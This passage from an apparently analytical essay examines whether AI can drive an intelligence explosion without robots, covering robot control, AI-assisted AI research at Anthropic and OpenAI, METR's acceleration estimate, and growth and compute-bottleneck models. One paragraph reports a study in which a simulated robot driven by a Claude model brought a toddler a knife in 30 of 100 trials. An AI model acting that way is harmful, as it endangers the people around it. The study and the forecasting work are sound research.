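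He argues that the actuators are already good enough. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Robots also don't have to use human tools, since engineers can mount a tool directly on the arm. That would have solved the problem with HRP-5P, the plasterboard robot whose hand couldn't pull a screwdriver's trigger.

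Taken literally, the claim about remote jobs is nearly true by definition. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, like that of the three people supervising Naruse Dam from 400 kilometres away, so an AI system that couldn't do it couldn't do every remote job. The inference is sound, but it doesn't tell us whether an AI system that was superb at software, mathematics and AI research would be any good at operating a robot. Binder's AI, which could do every remote job, might arrive years after one that could do most office work.

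Current models suggest that an AI can be good at abstract reasoning and bad at physical tasks. They can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but they can't reliably put a dish in a rack. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) describes a more alarming example of the same gap. Claude models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The study was designed to find failures, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be much lower. Still, a model can know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and fail to apply that knowledge when it controls a robot.

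Speed is another difference. Most remote jobs let a worker stop and think, but a falling robot needs an immediate response. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a walking robot's joints directly would take about 83 commands a second, and the models they tested managed fewer than one every two seconds. They paused the simulation while the models generated each command, so the results were better than the models could have achieved in real time. A model can partly get around this by writing a fast program to do the balancing, much as human operators rely on automatic controllers. In the same study, some models' programs kept a four-legged robot standing, though only for nearly two seconds, by sending commands much faster than the models could themselves.

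The history of remote control is Binder's best evidence about hardware, and the way VLAs learn strengthens it. To collect demonstrations, a person usually operates the robot by remote control and does the task many times. If the person succeeds, the robot's hands are good enough for that task, and any later failure by the AI must come from its control. This reasoning applies to folding laundry, turning a key and spreading peanut butter, but not to tasks that nobody has managed to do through a robot, where Brooks's argument about touch matters most.

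Remote operators also grew up with bodies. A surgeon at a console knows roughly how hard to pull on a thread, even without a sense of touch from the machine, after pulling on things since infancy. So remote control shows what a machine can do when its operator already has physical experience. A defender of the embodiment thesis could accept all of Binder's examples and still deny that AI could get the same results. General-purpose models have recently succeeded at controlling robot arms, which makes that denial harder to maintain, at least for simple tasks.

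A reader of Inference Magazine made Binder's point differently, arguing that people can learn to use an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so if AI couldn't do it better than people, there wouldn't have been a true intelligence explosion. The article itself argues that some jobs would still need better hardware, and that inventing artificial muscles or skin takes physical experiments as well as intelligence. These experiments would include testing whether a new material survives a month of hard use.

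Binder is probably right that control is the biggest limit on what existing robots can do. If so, better AI could make many machines more useful very quickly. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the language model to a puppeteer that could operate any robot with an internet connection, without new sensors, motors or computer chips. But the model could only operate robots that exist, and Binder's estimates of how fast their number could grow depend on much more than control.

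### Has robot data made general AI better?

AI has advanced robotics. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the first Gemini Robotics was Google's general model Gemini 2.0 with physical actions added as a new kind of output. AI now also helps with the research. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how the language model Gemini 4 Argon turned recordings of real scenes into thousands of simulated trials for training Gemini Robotics 2.5, and helped researchers work out why the robot had failed at a task.

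There is much less evidence for the reverse effect. The most interesting example comes from the robotics company Generalist, whose GEN-1.5 model combines language-model training with a large amount of physical data. When GEN-1.5 was asked to put a block in a bowl covered by a sheet of paper, it removed the paper first, although nobody had told it to. Pete Florence, the company's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people had suspected robots' ability to handle new situations came entirely from the language model. He now thinks the physical data contribute a lot.

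If Florence is right, robot data can teach a model something fairly general about objects. But he was describing how well GEN-1.5 controls robots, which doesn't show that the data would improve a model's mathematics or programming. The day after the announcement, Robocurve found that Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, could also deal with the paper and put the block in the bowl, though it took seven minutes and a specialised model took seven seconds. In this case, physical data seem to have made the robot faster without giving it an insight that the general model lacked.

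There is little sign that GPT-6 Astra's abilities came from robots. OpenAI promoted it for using computers and making three-dimensional models of things like houses and car transmissions, and its skill with robot arms surprised roboticists. Robotics may have contributed something, since web data include videos of robots and code for controlling them, but learning from such data is very different from learning through a body.

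Robot data might still improve a general model. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a large amount of robot data and one without, and compare them on tasks that don't involve robots. These could include designing machinery, where knowledge of weight and friction should be most likely to help.

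## AI companies that use AI to develop AI

Companies already use language models to help build better language models. Their experience is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI without a body can take over designing AI.

### One cycle of development

Companies develop a new model in six steps, which they repeat and overlap. People do nearly all of the work at a computer, but some steps also depend on manual work.

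| Step | Work at a computer | Work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher decides what to change, such as the mix of training data | None |
| Code | Engineers write the programs that make the change | None |
| Experiment | Researchers train small models with and without the change and compare them | Technicians keep the computers running |
| Training run | Engineers train the full model, often for months, and fix problems as they arise | Technicians replace failed parts; builders and electricians may first have to expand the data centre |
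| Evaluation | Testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour | Usually none, unless a test involves a laboratory or a robot |
| Release | The company makes the model available to customers and its own staff | Technicians may have to install more chips |

A training run has two main parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Later training makes the model more useful, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks.

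A training run can fail because of a fault in the software or in the machinery. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. If the cause had been a burnt-out chip or a leaking cooling pipe, Claude might have identified the faulty part, but a technician would have had to replace it.

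People now do this physical work. It is separate enough from research that a technician doesn't have to understand the model and a researcher may never see the data centre, so AI can take over much of the researcher's job without changing the technician's.

### Anthropic's own figures

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on the company's use of AI to write code. It reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

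More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But the gain could still be large. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes informal research updates called *Notes*. In one of them, Thomas Kwa calculates from the rise that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers get done.

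Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the program, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. Still, the test is a small version of the experiment step, and Claude went from helpful to superhuman at this fixed-goal task in under a year.

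Choosing the goal is harder to automate. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: roughly, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

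Another experiment tested models' judgment during research. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It judged the model's answer better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. These figures alone would be misleading, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

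By September Anthropic had an index of AI's share of the company's research and development work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's busiest internal platform at any one time. Claude didn't work with full autonomy in any area, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, testing a solution and putting it into use without human involvement. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the figures depend on how it classified those records.

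### METR's outside estimate

Anthropic chose these measurements itself and had earlier relied partly on a survey asking staff how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports in May and concluded that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

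From mid-August to late October, Anthropic let METR study internal data and interview about 15 key employees. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

The main measurement was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, including scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the central result, that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based also on the interviews and other data, METR judges that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

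METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of twice its old pace.

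This is the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report, and it removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

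The removals don't obviously make the estimate too high. Anthropic had said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of that report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

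The measurement has its own weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. People can also cause an acceleration by inventing a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025.

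Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of the best internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. But even if the staff were right, the company wouldn't move 12 times faster, because the work that AI doesn't speed up would take up most of the time. By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If coding takes half of a project's time, making the coding 12 times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times faster. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

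### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed how well the company's models, after pretraining, predict OpenAI code that was kept out of their training data. The measure is loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was about as unsure of the next piece of code as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the third model as someone choosing among 2.1.

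OpenAI's plot of these scores shows a steep acceleration in 2026, but its research as a whole may not have sped up by the same amount. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that period, but mostly through training after pretraining, which this measure leaves out. Because the measured pace was so slow before, even a moderate improvement would look fast. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape could result from how OpenAI measured the scores, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of text to test on.

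The record is even weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. It gives no figures for either, but adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Pachocki expects that share to grow. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when a better model suddenly began to solve them. He thinks pretraining research could see many sudden advances too, as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have also overlooked simple ideas for years. He concedes that the field relies more on experiments than mathematics does. AI could run these experiments on computers, without a robot, but each one takes time and chips, whereas a model can often test a mathematical idea by reasoning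 alone.

### Research that AI still does badly

The cycle would be closed if AI could complete it without people. The clearest evidence that it couldn't in 2026 comes from the "shadow evaluations" experiment, which Salvaggio used to argue that AI can't improve itself alone. The agents had six days to answer the question behind each unpublished paper and write their own paper, and the original authors rejected the results.

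The authors may have judged the agents unfairly because they preferred their own way of answering the question. But the agents also kept going after an approach had plainly failed, which is harder to excuse. Anthropic's agents did far better on the supervision problem, probably in part because they had a score to raise. An agent can use a score to see that an experiment has failed, but with only a research question it has to decide for itself what counts as failure.

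Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the shadow evaluations with newer models, so it isn't clear whether the result still holds. The indirect evidence is mixed. Models have become better at suggesting the next step in an investigation, and OpenAI credits AI with some of its recent designs. But according to McCandlish's summary of METR's November findings, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

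Benchmarks may make full automation look closer than it is. METR estimates the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, that a model can complete half the time. This length grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday work, where goals are vague and nobody has prepared the problem. He adds that OpenAI's internal figures grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than well-known forecasts had implied. METR has found a similar gap in code quality. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

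### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that an explosion would require models to keep improving themselves without outside help, each improvement to produce a bigger one, and the process to keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential. He also thinks that as a company adds agents and compute, a growing share of their work is repetitive or wasted.

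Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can try thousands of small changes and keep those that lower a model's loss. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful, and a leading model has to be good at many things at once. He thinks the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

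Lambert also borrows an argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who believed that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of progress, though, and human inventors didn't become more intelligent with each patent. AIs that do research might become more intelligent with each advance, so the history of patents is weak evidence about whether they could improve faster than the problems get harder.

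The evidence published since Lambert's March 2026 forecast mostly counts against it. Anthropic's progress has sped up, and METR found no strong sign of diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. It also measured progress on well-specified tasks, which Lambert expected AI to be good at. If the friction lies in combining results and choosing directions, an index of well-specified tasks could keep rising for quite a while before anyone noticed the friction.

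### Self-improvement without robots

Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which hasn't begun. Recursive self-improvement has begun in the broader sense, which includes AI that only helps people with the work. Claude writes most of the code for future versions of Claude, and METR's estimate suggests that this is making a real difference to those versions' abilities.

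None of the published accounts attributes any of the speedup to robots. The work AI has taken over is writing code, running experiments and finding faults, all done on computers, and people still maintain the machines. So self-improvement can start without robots. The evidence for this is strong even though the size of the speedup is uncertain, because a speedup of 1.3 times would show it nearly as well as a speedup of three times.

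The faster progress so far isn't yet an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of better models would raise the pace again. If AI doubled the pace only once, ten years' worth of progress would take five. About a year of faster progress isn't enough to distinguish a single speedup from an explosion, so forecasts of full automation vary. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index puts AI research close to full automation by the end of 2027, whereas a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026 gave about 2032 for 99% automation.

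Full automation would also make physical work more important. As long as people choose the experiments and review the code, they slow the process down much more than the technicians do. Once AI systems take over those tasks, Anthropic expects the pace to depend on the supply of compute and on how efficiently the systems learn to use it. It lists chip manufacturing and the growth of the electricity grid among the possible constraints. It also thinks that robotics might quickly follow recursive self-improvement, as the argument for AI first would predict. But robots could still be needed later to keep the process going, if AI systems ran out of ways to improve using the chips they already had.

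## How far software can improve on a fixed supply of chips

An intelligence explosion could happen without robots if AI systems could improve their software far enough on the chips that companies already have. Otherwise, it would have to wait for more or better chips, and whether robots could help make them would matter much more.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought has estimated how strong each of its three feedback loops is and how far each could go. It measures progress in effective compute, the number of calculations chips perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A training method that gets the same result from half the calculations doubles effective compute. The table shows room for growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

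| Loop | Main delay | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for growth | Needs robots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude | No |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adopt a design and make the chips | About 65% | About 6 | No |
| Chip production | Years, to build a factory | About 80% | About 5, using energy available on Earth | Yes |

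Automating a loop would always speed up progress at first. The percentages are the chances that progress would then keep accelerating instead of slowing down again. It keeps accelerating if doubling the effort put into the loop more than doubles its output, because the next doubling can then draw on more than twice as much.

Chip production is the most likely to pass this test. Twice as many robots can build about twice as many machines, so even a small improvement in the robots' design would more than double output. Each doubling of hardware research has produced about five doublings in the number of calculations a dollar buys, although that research included laboratories and equipment as well as thinking. Software is closest to the threshold, with an estimated 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

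Forethought gives software and chip technology together about a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together about 90%. On these numbers, acceleration would depend on robots in only about 15% of cases. Forethought calls the numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Even without robots, AI would still need people to refit the factories for each new chip design.

### When self-improvement speeds up

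Several recent models of the software loop adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe human research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford University, sets out the version for AI:

rate of improvement in *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The symbols mean the following:

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, or how much research labour it can get out of each chip.
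- *C* is the compute that the company devotes to self-improvement.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how much it helps to add researchers. It is at most 1, and it is lower if they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

If the supply of chips is fixed, the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. The exponent includes λ because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, and β because those researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Progress speeds up if λ is bigger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

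Suppose the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. After that doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which makes research 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. But each percentage gain is now 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard. The extra researchers more than make up for this, so the second doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the first, or 11.2 months. The third takes 10.4 months, and the eleventh takes six.

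If λ is only 0.4, twice as many researchers make research 1.32 times as fast, which isn't enough to offset problems that are 1.41 times as hard. Each doubling then takes about 7% longer than the last. The second takes 12.9 months, the third 13.8 months and the eleventh 24 months.

In the first example, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about seven and a half years and a million times as efficient in about 11. In the second, reaching those levels takes about 14 and 42 years. The doubling times in the first example also shrink so quickly that, under the equation, infinitely many doublings occur in just under 15 years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. A fairly small change in λ is enough to produce it. Ord warns that near this border the outcome depends on differences too fine for today's rough measurements to detect.

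The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because *A* measures efficiency and not intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become smarter.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a similar equation to make a forecast. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Forethought estimates that software would immediately start to improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. This is partly a guess, although it draws on a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of how much such systems would speed up AI progress overall ranged from 2 to 20 times.

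This initial jump matters a great deal, even if progress slows afterwards. Forethought assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, so progress eight times as fast would double it in about 11 days. If each doubling then took 1.07 times as long as the last, efficiency would double about 17 times in the first year, compared with four times at the recent pace.

If each doubling instead took 0.93 times as long as the one before, the equation would reach infinity in under six months. Forethought therefore assumes that software has a limit, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude beyond the starting point, and that progress slows as software approaches it. This limit is one of the least certain numbers in the model.

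The simulations give about a 60% chance that self-improvement would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The forecast is conservative in assuming that the company gets no new chips during the year, but less so in assuming that nobody pauses the work to check that it's safe and that more thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of chips.

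### The compute bottleneck

That last assumption may be wrong, because researchers usually have to test an idea on a computer to see whether it works. If a million AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

Economists have a standard formula for problems like this, in which two inputs can partly replace each other. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that the ease of swapping one input for the other is always the same. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

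speed of progress = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do.

If ρ = −0.2 and *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows, the first term in the brackets stays at ½ and the second shrinks towards zero, because *L*^−0.2 is 1 divided by the fifth root of *L*. The sum therefore falls from 1 towards ½. Since 1/ρ is −5, the speed of progress rises from 1 towards (½)^−5, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. Even infinitely many perfect researchers couldn't make progress more than 32 times as fast. A thousand times as much thinking would make it about 10 times as fast, and a million times as much, about 24 times.

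Progress 32 times as fast would still be a huge change, but it might not last. Once the speed was close to the cap, adding researchers would barely help, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. If β were 0.5, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 1.41 times as long as the one before.

The research group Epoch AI has made this objection using an estimate of ρ from American factories, about −0.4, which would cap the speedup at about six times. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide. Studies of factories typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could increase the amount of thinking a millionfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers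 smarter. Eight AI researchers guessed that AI progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Davidson also argues that the formula holds the wrong quantity fixed. Research needs experiments, and when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are really informative, and that those grow as the models do. But over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. This didn't slow the improvement of software.

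Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that the bottleneck is unlikely to stop an explosion in its early stages. That seems a little optimistic. With a thousand times as much thinking, the speedup is about 32 if ρ = 0 but about 10 if ρ = −0.2, so at the lower value the bottleneck would already have reduced the speedup by two thirds. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

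### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of researchers and compute as prices changed between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to staff. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more thinking can make up for a lack of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, which corresponds to a negative ρ.

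Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on what they used as the compute input. With raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which suggests that they are very good substitutes. With the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers were useless without extra experiments.

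The answers differ because calculations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute as calculations got cheaper, which is what we would expect if compute could replace people. But the leading models grew so quickly that experiments at their scale became more expensive relative to researchers' pay. Companies kept moving money towards compute anyway, which suggests that they needed the experiments and couldn't replace them with more staff.

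Davidson and the sceptics disagree about the same thing. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, better software lets them run more of them. If they need large ones, it doesn't, because a company that becomes twice as efficient will also train a more capable leading model, and the experiments will have to grow with it. Whitfill and Wu think a software explosion is plausible in the first case. In the second, it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

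The data can't show which case is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because that was the reported ratio at OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, since it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. But if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the leading models shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely.

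### How long each cycle takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to finish a better model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how explosive the process can be.

If every cycle takes at least a day, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to *A*, so *A* can't reach infinity by that date, however large the gains are, and there is no finite-time singularity.

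Cycles that keep getting shorter may still not produce a singularity. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. But if each cycle takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. A singularity then requires only that the gains add up without limit, which they can do even if each is smaller than the one before. Ord concludes that mathematical singularities depend much more on shortening the cycles than on increasing the gain from each one.

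The time each round of self-improvement takes is very unlikely to shrink to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that probably won't improve it much if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades to design. Robots might build a chip factory faster than people, but they would still need some minimum time.

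This result doesn't rule out a Singularity in the ordinary sense, which doesn't require infinite intelligence. Ord thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the cycle, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off. Even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year, which could be very dangerous. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still considered one a credible possibility.

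### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. If his estimate is comparable with Forethought's number of doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, that number would be roughly 0.1 to 0.2, well below Forethought's range.

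According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before, and that steady progress takes exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

In the later *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam finds that in experiments, extra agents get through many problems faster but add surprisingly little ability to solve harder ones. This would mean a low λ in the growth equation, which can turn an accelerating loop into one that slows down. But the experiments used many copies of the same model. Self-improvement would also produce better models, which may solve problems that many copies of a weaker model can't.

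In September Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. The best evidence against that part of the case is METR's November finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, mostly because of AI. The finding doesn't refute the estimate of 5 to 10, because even a weak feedback loop can produce a single speedup.

The estimate is less certain than it sounds. In a note on a paper that two of its researchers wrote with seven other economists, METR (2026) reports that the most uncertain link in the paper's model is how much the discovery of better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Measuring the strength of the loop requires knowing this. The economists considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam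 also wants better data, and concedes that forecasters have often underestimated AI.

### Whether data will run short

AI could also run out of things to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Tom Reed, a former researcher at the organisation GovAI, thinks much of the knowledge needed for AI research isn't written down. Some of it is in experts' heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done yet. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, the recordings would take months to collect and the first attempt to use them would fail. Delays like this could make an intelligence explosion take several years longer.

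Peter McIntyre, whose company makes practice tasks for AI models, sees a similar shortage today. Designing good tasks requires experts, and some fields have very few.

Davidson replies that AI could become much better at learning from limited data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that such efficient learning is possible. If AI found an equally efficient way to learn, it could practise mostly in digital environments and need only a little real-world data to check that the method also worked outside them.

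In July, Transformer quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among the sceptics, as expecting AI to need vast numbers of recordings of human experts at work, but by November Patel was answering the sceptics. Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a comparison of the text collections and model designs that researchers used for pretraining from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but the data had improved mainly because AI researchers had found better ways to filter text and generate new examples. Automated AI researchers could take over this kind of work without first becoming experts in law or medicine.

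Patel's evidence is quite good for pretraining but weaker for the later training that McIntyre's company works on, because somebody has to know what good work in a field looks like before a model can practise it. Reed's example about TSMC is mostly a problem for the two chip loops, since an AI system can improve a training method without knowing how a technician cleans a machine.

The data objection may therefore be more serious for the stage after the software loop. An AI system that has mastered AI research on a server could still lack the experience to run a factory. Robots could collect some of that experience, but people wearing cameras could too.

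### Erdil's forecast

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that software alone will cause an intelligence explosion within three years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

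Erdil doubts there will be a software explosion, mainly because it would require a lot to go right. With a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, AI would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use both, until efficiency had improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is good enough to expect this.

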